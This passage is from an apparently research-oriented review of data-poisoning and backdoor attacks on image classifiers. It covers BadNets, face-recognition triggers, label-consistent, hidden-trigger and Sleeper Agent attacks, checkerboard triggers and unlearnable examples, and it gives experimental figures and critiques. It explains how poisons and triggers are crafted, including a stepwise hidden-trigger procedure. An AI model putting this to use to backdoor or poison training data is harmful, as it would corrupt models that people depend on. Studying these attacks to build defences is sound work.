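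| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The average accuracy hides a 12-point drop on speed-limit signs in the network with the bomb trigger. Accuracy on clean stop signs fell by at most 1.9 points. This pattern is odd for a collision, because the poisons look like stop signs and should do most of their harm there.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

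In the last convolutional layer of a poisoned network, BadNets found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger had no effect on the other neurons. BadNets then retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the network might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, where an unpoisoned network scored 70.2%. Multiplying the weights leading into the three groups by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Editing weights goes beyond data poisoning, but the result is good evidence that these neurons cause the errors.

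The inserted feature can be spread across many neurons. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) measures it as a direction in feature space, by taking the average activations of images with the trigger and subtracting the average for the same images without it.

### Faces

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies a weaker attacker, who can only add training images and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. The victim trains a face-recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. An attack counts as a success only if the network gives the false name a probability above 0.85.

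Some of the attacks blend a picture $k$ into a face $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the poisons, to hide the trigger from anyone who looks at the data, and a larger one at test time. Chen and colleagues tried a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a fixed pattern of random noise. These are some of their results in percent, with a test strength of 0.2 for the success rates:

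| Trigger | Strength in training | Success, 115 poisons | Success, 577 poisons | Clean accuracy, 1,154 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 83.0 | 99.9 | 95.6 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 75.4 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 38.5 | 85.9 | 96.9 |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 97.7 |

An unpoisoned network was 97.8% accurate. For each trigger, the fainter version reduced clean accuracy more. A face with 2% of a cartoon blended in is almost a plain mislabelled face, so it collides with the clean photographs of the same person. The differences in accuracy are small, but they are in the direction Flynn and colleagues predict.

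The budgets are a tiny share of the whole dataset (115 poisons are about 0.02%) but a much larger share of a single class. Each person has about 470 photographs on average, so 577 poisons would usually outnumber the clean photographs of the person they are labeled as.

Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto the faces. With 57 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time using a medium-sized pair, and accuracy on clean data stayed between 97.5% and 98%. Other glasses never activated the backdoor, so the network had learned to recognise this particular pair.

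Real glasses were less reliable. Five people each wore them for five photographs, and the poisons used to test each person included the photographs of the other four. With 40 poisons, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons.

The smallest attack in the paper needed only five poisons, all copies of one photograph with slight random noise added and another person's name as the label. It succeeded in all ten runs. Because it has no separate trigger, it is closer to a targeted attack by someone who controls the labels than to a backdoor attack.

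### Why clean accuracy survives

In the two-feature classifier, the weight on the white square does not affect how the model classifies a clean image, because the model multiplies that weight by zero. Similarly, if the dedicated neurons in the traffic-sign network are inactive on clean signs, their outgoing weights have no effect on the output for those signs.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested how the number of poisoned training images affects a backdoor on CIFAR-10. They put a small red square on 1% of the training images, labelled them all as one class, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a network was trained on, the more strongly its outputs favoured the attacker's label on images with the square. Its outputs on clean images didn't depend on the number of poisoned images. The test covers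 only a narrow range of poisoned-image counts, because a random half of the data nearly always contains between 215 and 285 of the 500.

### What makes a feature easy to insert

The attack works better if the inserted feature is rare in clean data. In the example from the first section, the 108 poisoned coats and dresses all have a white square and the label "coat". If 1% of the clean images also had a white square, with correct labels, there would be 54 clean dresses with a square labelled "dress" and 54 poisoned ones labelled "coat". The model could then do no better than chance at predicting the label of a dress with a square, and the feature insertion would have become a feature collision.

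An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer should also pair the feature with the same label every time. When Gu and colleagues gave each poisoned traffic sign a randomly chosen wrong label, the network misclassified 98.7% of signs with the trigger, but nothing in the training labels favored one wrong answer over the other.

Larger and more striking features usually need fewer poisons. Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto the poisons at 20% opacity and showed them at full opacity at test time. With 57 poisons, medium-sized purple sunglasses worked over 90% of the time and large black-framed reading glasses only 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair worked over 90% of the time.

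How striking a trigger is depends on the network. When the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained face network, 11 poisons with a random-noise trigger were enough for a 99.9% success rate at a test strength of 0.5. The Hello Kitty trigger required 1,154 poisons to reach 92.7% at a test strength of 0.2. A frozen extractor can't learn to detect a new pattern, so the attack probably depends on how strongly the extractor's existing features respond to the trigger.

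### Spare capacity

A model also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* calculates this memorisation capacity for several kinds of model. If the clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions that a linear classifier can use, the capacity is at least $d - s$. If a model has a capacity of $k$, an attacker can insert $k$ different triggers at once.

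The number of poisons that guarantees success depends on how complex the model is and how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the number of clean examples. The share of poisons can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean dataset grows. The attacker may not need to know what the clean data look like. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction is very likely to work as a trigger, because it lies mostly outside the part of the space the clean data occupy.

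At the other extreme, the capacity is zero if the clean data fill a solid region around the origin and the classifier's boundary must be flat and pass through the origin. Tilting the boundary to fit a poisoned example would misclassify some clean data.

These results assume that a perfect classifier exists and that training produces a model that makes no errors on the training data, including the poisons. Zero capacity therefore rules out a perfect backdoor but not a partial one. In one case that Flynn and colleagues analyse, the classes overlap and the clean data vary equally in every direction. A linear model has no unused direction for the trigger, but it still learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's label to some degree.

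### The direction and strength of a trigger

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* counts an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. Whether an attack can succeed depends on the share of poisons, the direction and length of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The analysis assumes that clean data become rarer with distance from the centre of their class.

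Under this assumption, a trigger's effectiveness depends on how many clean examples lie as far out as the trigger moves an image. If the data are normally distributed, about 2.3% lie more than two standard deviations out in any given direction, but only 0.1% lie more than three. This is why a trigger of fixed length works best in the direction where the clean data vary least.

In that analysis, the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues fix the test trigger and vary the training trigger, which is why they find that a trigger can be too strong. For the squared loss and a small share of poisons $\phi$, their formula for the best training strength simplifies to roughly

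$$\alpha^\star \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + \lambda/\tau}{\phi}}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction, $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights and $\tau$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the trigger. This $s$ is a standard deviation, not the number of dimensions above. With a negligible penalty, the best strength is about 10 standard deviations for 1% of poisons and 4.5 for 5%. The largest weight that the model can put on the trigger is proportional to $1/\alpha^\star$, so in a direction with little variance the best trigger is both weaker and more effective.

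Flynn and colleagues also found this effect of direction in ResNet-18, even though their theory covers only linear models.

The formula also implies that the best training trigger gets weaker as the number of poisons grows, and the random-noise results of Chen and colleagues fit this. The stronger training trigger did better with 115 poisons (53.7% against 38.5%), but the weaker one did better with 577 (85.9% against 75.0%). This evidence is only suggestive, because the Hello Kitty results show no such reversal between the same two poison counts.

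### A kernel model of the attack

The weight on a trigger also levels off as the attacker adds poisons. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives this for kernel ridge regression, which is an exact model of certain very wide networks. The method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to every training input, with a penalty $\lambda$ that discourages extreme fits. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ training examples are poisons, that the model sees them as nearly identical, and that they all have the label $y$. The output for a triggered test image then shifts by

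$$\Delta = y\,k_0\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m}$$

where $k_0$ is the similarity between the test image and the poisons, and $k_\zeta$ is the similarity of the poisons to each other. If $k_\zeta = 1$ and $q = m/n$ is the share of poisons, the shift is $q/(q+\lambda)$ of its maximum. It reaches half the maximum at $q = \lambda$ and 90% at $q = 9\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.0001$, that is one poison in 10,000 training examples and then nine. The two-feature classifier also needed a share of poisons proportional to the penalty.

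The formula assumes that the poisons form a tight cluster and that clean examples hardly affect the output there, so it effectively presupposes that the attack works by insertion. To support the assumption, Granziol measured the features of CIFAR-10 images in a network trained with 1% poisons. The trigger moved the average of each other class to between a fifth and a third of its original distance from the attacker's class. Every class also became less spread out, but the clusters kept 40–90% of their original spread and so were still far from points. Training on the poisons had also changed these features before they were measured, whereas the features in a kernel model are fixed from the start.

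Granziol's experiments also bear on the role of capacity. He added a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the pixels change, and he proves that this penalty reduces the kernel model's ability to fit data. He then trained a 110-layer network with 2% poisons and randomly cropped and flipped images. These are the results in percent:

| Strength of penalty | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
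|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Accuracy and attack success both fall as the penalty grows, as expected if the backdoor uses spare capacity. Granziol concludes that a penalty combined with altered training images can make networks "immune to data poisoning", but the last row contradicts this. With the strongest penalty, the attack seemed to have failed after 90 epochs but worked 71% of the time after 450, so the penalty had mostly delayed the insertion. Longer training also didn't make the networks much safer for a given accuracy, since two of them were about 79% accurate and the attack succeeded 71–72% of the time on both.

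### Ordinary objects as triggers

Under Hong and colleagues' definition, the inserted feature can be something the targets already share, in which case nobody has to alter a test image. For example, a model that links a certain kind of hat to the label "cat" may misclassify any photograph that contains such a hat.

In most experiments with real objects, the attacker doesn't have to edit the test photograph but still has to get the object into the scene. This is true of the Post-it note and the glasses, and of the seven everyday objects that *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) uses as triggers.

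*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search datasets such as ImageNet for objects that often appear next to the labelled ones. Relabelling images that contain these objects turns the images into poisons without changing a pixel. Models trained on these poisons behaved like models trained on photographs that researchers had collected by hand for such attacks.

Each of these poisons, taken alone, is an ordinary flipped label and looks like a pure collision. The attack differs from random label flipping only in that all the flipped labels are on images that contain the same object, which the model can use to tell them apart from the rest. The attacker probably has to relabel most of the images that contain the object. Otherwise, the remaining ones contradict the new rule, as the clean dresses with a white square did.

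### Whether a trigger differs from other features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell an inserted feature from a natural one without further assumptions. They support this with examples instead of a proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". The poisoned images are plausible and correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag them.

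The other examples involve no attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers similarly tend to make CIFAR-10 models predict "deer". If natural features behave exactly like triggers, a method that finds triggers will also find natural features, unless it assumes something about the data or the attack.

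The tennis ball is a weak example, because the photograph does show a tennis ball and the label is arguably correct. The antlers are a better one, since a horse with antlers pasted on is still a horse. Even so, the conclusion holds only for someone who has only the training set. A model's owner may also know who supplied each image, or have a trusted collection in which the white square never occurs. Khaddaj and colleagues would count this as an assumption, but it is a mild one. Their argument rules out a detector that works against every possible trigger, but a detector could still work against most of the triggers that attackers have used.

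They propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on images with a certain feature, measured as support for their training label, when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example changes the output. The trigger is supposed to be stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training images. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that $g$ is low without poisons and high after a successful attack, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

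This doesn't establish where the steep part is, and their method measures strength at only one share of the poisons. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption in eight attacks on CIFAR-10, by checking how well an estimate of the trigger's strength at each training image separated poisons from clean images. In seven attacks, a random poison scored higher than a random clean image at least 97% of the time. In the other, with 5% poisons, this happened only 61% of the time, little better than chance. The networks in that test had trained on random halves of the data, which contained so many poisons that one more made no difference. When the researchers used random subsets of 30% instead, the figure rose to 99%. The low score reflects the levelling-off in Granziol's formula, where a trigger can look weak because the model has learned it so easily.

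An attacker might also deliberately choose a weak trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that some natural feature would then make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger rather than that feature. But the owner has a reason to flag the trigger, because the attacker knows about it and intends to use it.

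## Backdoor attacks with correctly labelled poisons

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" reveals the attack to anyone who looks at it. An attacker who wants to avoid this, or who doesn't control the labels, can add the trigger only to images that already belong to the class they want the model to predict. But the model can classify those images from their ordinary features, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

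Tsipras, Turner and Mądry demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). (Other papers usually cite their attack under Turner's name, after a 2018 version.) They put a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner of images from one class and left the labels unchanged. Even when they did this to a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work.

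In the two-feature classifier, the backdoor takes about 17 times as many training steps with correct labels as with false ones. Suppose a share $q$ of the data are coats with a white square and the correct label "coat", and $w_1$ is held at 2. Each step raises $w_2$ by $\eta q\,(1-\sigma(2+w_2))$, and the model classifies a dress with a square as a coat once $w_2$ passes 2, which takes about $49/(\eta q)$ steps. The model already gives the coats with squares a probability of 0.88 of being coats before it has learned anything about the square, so their gradient starts small and shrinks further as $w_2$ grows.

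### Weakening the ordinary features

The attacker can speed this up by making the garment harder to recognise. If the poisons have a garment feature $x_1$ other than 1, the same calculation gives:

| Garment feature of the poisons | Steps until a dress with a square becomes a "coat" |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary coat) | $49/(\eta q)$ |
| 0 (no recognisable garment) | $8.4/(\eta q)$ |
| −1 (a dress, as far as the model can tell) | $2.9/(\eta q)$ |

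In the last row, the handicap has disappeared.

Tsipras and colleagues did this to photographs in two ways. The first uses a generative adversarial network, which turns short lists of numbers into realistic images. For example, the attacker finds the lists that best reproduce a bird and a dog, moves the bird's list 20% of the way towards the dog's, and generates an image from the result. In the second, the attacker changes the bird's pixels by about 5 per pixel value, on a scale of 255, to raise the loss of a separately trained network as much as possible. In both cases, the attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird", which still looks right to a person.

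With 75 poisons (0.15% of the training data) made by the second method, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. *HaS-Nets* (2020) reproduced the first method with a quarter of the class poisoned and reported success rates of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST.

Without the trigger, the altered bird would be a plain feature collision, since it has features of another class and the label "bird". The trigger lets the network fit that label without changing how it treats the other class. Two results suggest that this happens. Throughout training, the loss on the poisons was no higher than on clean images, but it stayed high when Tsipras and colleagues removed the trigger from the same poisons. When they poisoned every image in a class, the network misclassified all clean test images of that class, because it had learned to recognise the class only by the trigger.

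Changing the pixels worked better than interpolation. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that interpolated images are blurry and have few clear features of any class, so the network can fit them by linking the trigger only weakly to the label, which isn't enough to override the features in a clear photograph. The two-feature classifier behaves the same way. A poison with $x_1 = 0$ gets the right label as soon as $w_2$ is positive, but a dress with a square is misclassified only when $w_2 > 2$. A poison with $x_1 = -1$ also gets the right label only when $w_2 > 2$, so a model that fits it has learned a link strong enough for the attack.

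The attack can fail if the victim alters the training images. Random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner nearly useless. When Tsipras and colleagues copied the trigger into all four corners, the attack worked even better than without the crops and flips. The trigger is also visible in the training data. A faint version, which changed pixel values by only 16, needed around 300 poisons instead of 75.

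### Hiding the trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training images altogether. They use feature-space matching, but match the poisons to images with the trigger instead of to one test image. The attacker picks a source class, whose images the model should get wrong, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with clean images from the class whose label the attacker wants.
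2. Paste the trigger at random positions on randomly chosen images from the source class.
3. Pair each poison with the triggered image closest to it in feature space.
4. Change the poison's pixels slightly to bring the pair closer together, by at most 16 in total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new images and positions, for up to 5,000 rounds.

The constant redrawing is meant to make the trigger work anywhere on images that the attacker has never seen.

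In the main experiment, the victim trained only the last layer of AlexNet to tell two ImageNet classes apart, with 800 clean images and 100 poisons in the attacker's class. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 43.7% on source images with the trigger, but only from 99.3% to 98.2% on clean images.

Saha and colleagues also compared their poisons with ordinary backdoor poisons. With only two classes, every error is a success for the attacker, so the success rates follow from the accuracies (in percent):

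| Poisons | Visible trigger, false label | Hidden trigger, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| 400 | 77.7 | 78.6 |

The results are similar because the last layer receives only an image's features. If a poison's features match those of a triggered source image, the layer gives both the same output, so training on the poison with its correct label has the same effect on the layer as training on the triggered image with a false label. The classifier thus learns the trigger from features, although no training image has it in its pixels.

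This equivalence depends on the frozen layers. In a variant that matched the poisons at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50% when the victim trained one layer and 65% when the victim trained three. The attack is also less successful when the trigger must work on many source classes. In a classifier with 20 classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 69% for a single source class but 31% when the trigger had to work on every class except the target, where chance was 5%.

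### How the two attacks did in the benchmark

Before running their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced both attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons for the attack of Tsipras and colleagues and 800 for that of Saha and colleagues. They then changed one condition at a time. These are the success rates in percent:

| Condition | Tsipras and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
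| Reproduction | 86 | 69 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 10 | 59 |
| Normalised, cropped and flipped images | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80 | 18 |
| Victim with an unfamiliar architecture | 86 | 2 |
| Frozen extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 2 | 25 |

The attacks in the last two rows have opposite weaknesses. The hidden trigger exists only in the features of the network used to craft the poisons, so a different network can't learn it from them. The visible trigger is in the pixels, so any network can learn it unless its feature extractor is frozen.

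In the benchmark itself, both attacks did badly. These are the success rates in percent:

| Setting | Tsipras and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known frozen extractor | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, unknown frozen extractor | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 1 | 2.7 |
| TinyImageNet, known frozen extractor | 3 | 3 |
| TinyImageNet, unknown frozen extractor | 1 | 0.5 |
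| TinyImageNet, trained from scratch | 0 | 0 |

The conditions somewhat disadvantage the visible trigger because the limit of 8 on pixel changes also applies to the trigger in the poisons. This makes it half as strong as the faintest trigger that Tsipras and colleagues tried. The result shows that the attack fails when the trigger is nearly invisible, but provides little evidence about how well it works when the attacker can use a visible one.

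### Gradient matching with a trigger

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) hides the trigger from a victim who trains every layer from scratch. It adapts gradient matching by replacing the single mislabelled target with many source images that have the trigger and the attacker's label, and it matches the average gradient of those images.

Gradient matching alone succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a poison budget of 1% and pixel changes of at most 16. Souri and colleagues raised the success rate to 63% by poisoning the images with the largest gradients instead of random ones. They raised it further to 85% by also retraining the attacker's network on the unfinished poisons four times during crafting, because a network trained only on clean data poorly predicts how the victim's network will respond. Accuracy on source images without the trigger fell by less than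 one percentage point.

In a comparison across three architectures, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80% of the time on average, while the attacks by Saha et al. and Tsipras et al. each succeeded about 4% of the time. The pixel limit again applied to the visible trigger. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent succeeded 44% of the time against ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05%.

The attack succeeds less often when the attacker can alter less of the training data or doesn't know the victim's architecture. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 25% with 50 poisons instead of 500, and 37% with pixel changes of at most 8. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 worked 29–32% of the time against two other architectures. Crafting them on several networks, none with the victim's architecture, raised this to 42–55%. Souri and colleagues warn that success varies widely between pairs of classes.

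The poisons don't have to come from the attacker's class. When Souri and colleagues chose them from all ten classes, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time with a budget of 1% and 67% with 3%. Suppose the attacker wants the label "dog" and one of the poisons is a truck labelled "truck". This poison can't stand in for a triggered image labelled "dog", as the poisons of Saha and colleagues do, but its gradient can still move the weights in a direction that helps the attacker. The network therefore learns the trigger even though none of the poisons contain it and not all of them collide with images that do.

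### Which images to poison

Some unaltered images are already hard to classify, and an attacker can put the trigger on those. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to find them. One common measure is how often a network "forgets" an image during training, meaning that it first classifies the image correctly and then gets it wrong. Wu and colleagues also consider which wrong classes the network predicts, and prefer images that it confuses with a variety of classes.

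They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and left the labels alone. These are the success rates in percent:

| Trigger | Random images | Highest loss | Most often forgotten | Best version of the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.2 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 82.1 |
| Blended picture | 53.4 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Fewer shades of blue | 1.4 | 28.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| Fewer shades of all colours | 1.2 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 83.9 |

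These attacks therefore depend more on which images are poisoned than on whether the trigger is a patch or a barely visible change of colour. The last column slightly overstates the results, because Wu and colleagues tried four versions of their measure and the best one differed between triggers. For the patch, the other three gave 69–79%, and one of them did worse than counting how often the network forgot an image.

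Hard images correspond to a low $x_1$ in the two-feature classifier. By choosing them, the attacker gets part of the effect that Tsipras and colleagues created by altering pixels, but must first train a network on similar data to find them.

In active learning, the victim's own model can select the poisons. It picks the images it classifies with the least confidence for its next round of training, and the poisons are designed to be hard to classify. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a poison selection rate of 81% on CIFAR-10 with this rule, compared with 12% for random selection.

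Even among carefully crafted poisons, some contribute more to an attack than others. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that could make a targeted attack succeed. This subset contained about 8% of the poisons when the victim trained from scratch and about 90% in transfer learning. The paper explains that when the target's gradient covers all the layers, small pixel changes can bring only a few images' gradients close to it. The same probably applies to Sleeper Agent, which would explain why choosing which images to poison helped it so much.

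### A trigger that needs no collision

*HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with false labels, but there are now exceptions. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of up to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 with only 20 correctly labelled poisons, or 0.04% of the training data. They chose the images at random and added the same faint checkerboard to each, changing every pixel by at most 10. They did nothing to weaken the images' ordinary features.

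The pattern comes from maximising

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger and $\Sigma$ describes how clean images vary. The expression is large if the trigger moves an image in a direction in which clean images hardly vary, the kind of direction that Flynn and colleagues also found to work best. The attacker doesn't have to measure $\Sigma$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, and under a simple model of this smoothness, the best pattern is one in which every pixel differs from its four neighbours.

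The two-feature classifier suggests why this can replace a collision. Making the trigger $a$ times as strong reduces the number of steps from $49/(\eta q)$ to $49/(a^2\eta q)$, so a trigger about four times as strong makes up for the correct labels. The checkerboard is faint to the eye but strong relative to the normal variation of photographs.

The attack is less efficient with more classes. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it needed 520 poisons to succeed 83% of the time. That is 0.4% of the dataset but about 40% of the attacker's class.

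### Crafting method and learned effect

When an attack is described as using "both" mechanisms, they may belong to different stages. The attacker may craft the poisons by feature collision, and the model may then learn an inserted feature from them. Hong and colleagues don't separate these stages when they list both mechanisms for targeted attacks. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, go further and treat "clean-label / feature-collision" as a single labelling strategy. But correct labels and feature collision are separate properties, since the checkerboard attack has correct labels and no collision, while a coat labelled "dress" is a collision with a false label.

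The crafting method mainly determines what the attacker has to know and which victims are vulnerable. Finding out what the model has learned requires testing it on new images with and without the trigger. Saha et al. crafted their poisons in nearly the same way as Shafahi et al., by matching features in a known network. Shafahi et al.'s poisons made the model misclassify a single fish, while Saha et al.'s made it misclassify many new images, but only when they had the trigger.

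## Indiscriminate attacks by feature insertion

An inserted feature normally can't lower accuracy on clean test images, because clean images don't have it. But an attacker who can alter the whole training set can use insertion to lower that accuracy. If every training image contains a faint pattern that matches its label, the network can fit the data using the patterns alone and may learn little about what the photographs show. It then does badly on clean test images, which lack the patterns. This attack is indiscriminate but works by insertion, contrary to the pairing that Hong and colleagues assumed.

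### Poisoning as protection

Few attackers control a whole training set, but people control the photographs they post, so most papers present the method as protection against unauthorised training. The owner adds a perturbation too faint to notice before publishing the images, and anyone who scrapes and trains on them ends up with a model that doesn't work. Such images are usually called "unlearnable examples". The poisoner is the data's owner, and the victim is whoever trains on the data without permission.

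Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, point out that owners can't change images they have already published, so the protection has to withstand every method invented later. It doesn't withstand adversarial training, an existing method. Networks trained this way reached 84–87% accuracy on nine of eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, about the same as on clean data. One of the nine used noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) that was designed to resist adversarial training. Unless stated otherwise, the victims below use standard training.

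### Error-minimising noise

An indiscriminate attacker usually tries to raise the victim's loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, choose the perturbations that make the training loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta_i}\; \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $x_i$, and no pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The labels stay correct. An example's gradient is proportional to the model's error on it, so an image that the model already fits perfectly has almost no effect on the weights. The poisoner makes the noise as follows:

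1. Train a source network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Adjust the noise to lower the network's loss further, staying within the limit.
3. Repeat until the network makes almost no errors.

The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class. On CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%, per-image noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from about 95% to 19.9%, and class-wide noise reduced it to 16.4%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, class-wide noise reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Noise made with ResNet-18 also worked against three other architectures.

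Even random noise works if all images in a class share it, but only after about 15 epochs, so a victim who stops early still gets a useful model. Random noise that differs between images does little harm because it can't help the network predict the label.

### How a pattern crowds out the garment

The classifier of coats and dresses needs one change to show the effect. Let the garment feature $x_1$ be $+s$ for a coat and $-s$ for a dress, where a small $s$ means that the model learns the garment slowly. Every training image also has a pattern $x_2$, which is +1 for coats and −1 for dresses. If $e$ is the model's error on a training image, each step raises the two weights by

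$$\eta\, s\, e \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\, e$$

The weights start at zero, so $w_1$ is always $s$ times $w_2$. With $s = 0.1$ and no patterns, the model takes about $840/\eta$ steps to give a clean coat a probability of 0.88. After the same number of steps with the patterns, it gives the poisoned coats a probability of 0.999 and a clean coat only 0.52. By then $e$ is about 0.001, so the model has nearly stopped learning.

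A probability of 0.52 still gives the correct class, but in a real photograph many other properties affect the score, and a weight this small on the garment would often be too weak to determine the prediction. The attack therefore depends on the network learning the pattern much faster than the real features. If both were equally easy to learn ($s = 1$), the model would learn both and classify clean images well.

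### Patterns that a linear model can sort

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property that makes these patterns easy to learn. They isolated the perturbations from four attacks with quite different objectives by subtracting the clean images, then trained linear classifiers to predict each image's label from its perturbation. The classifiers fitted 91.5–100% of the perturbations, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations are almost linearly separable, so flat boundaries can sort nearly all of them by label.

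This was true even of error-minimising noise that differs from image to image. Huang and colleagues had written that such noise has no explicit correlation with the label, so the optimisation seems to have created a correlation they did not intend.

To test whether separability is enough, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without optimising anything. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around each corner, and turned every point into an image by expanding each coordinate into an 8×8-pixel patch. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise was 13.5% accurate. Generating the noise took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. When they gave each pixel its own value instead, random crops and flips made the noise useless.

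Yu and colleagues call the perturbations shortcuts, the usual term for features that predict the label in training data but not in the real world. The standard example is a network that identifies cows by the grass behind them. Unlike the grass, an inserted shortcut is too faint to see, but networks still relied on it.

### Adversarial poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raise the loss, whereas Huang and colleagues lower it. They train a network on clean data, freeze its weights, and alter each training image within the same pixel limit until the network misclassifies it. The images keep their original labels. A victim network trained from scratch on the altered images was 6.25% accurate on CIFAR-10. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.5%.

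Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise, but it didn't stop networks from learning when it differed between images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the disagreement to the number of optimisation steps, as Huang and colleagues used 20 and Fowl and colleagues used 250.

In one version, the attacker alters the images in each class so that the crafting network sees them as a specific other class, such as all dogs as cats. On ImageNet, this reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the version that allows any wrong class reduced it only to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that without a fixed assignment, most images move towards a few classes, so the added features are of little use for predicting the label.

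### Collision or insertion?

Fowl and colleagues compare their poisons to mislabelled data, which would make them a collision. A dog with faint cat features and the label "dog" trains the network to associate those features with dogs. Their evidence for this is good:

- The victims confused the classes that the attacker had paired. After training on dogs with cat features, they classified clean cats as dogs.
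- Accuracy fell below the 10% that guessing would give. A network that has merely failed to learn should be near chance, while one that has learned the opposite can do worse.
- When Fowl and colleagues gave each poison the label that the crafting network assigned to it, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.7%. The altered images must therefore contain useful features of the other class.

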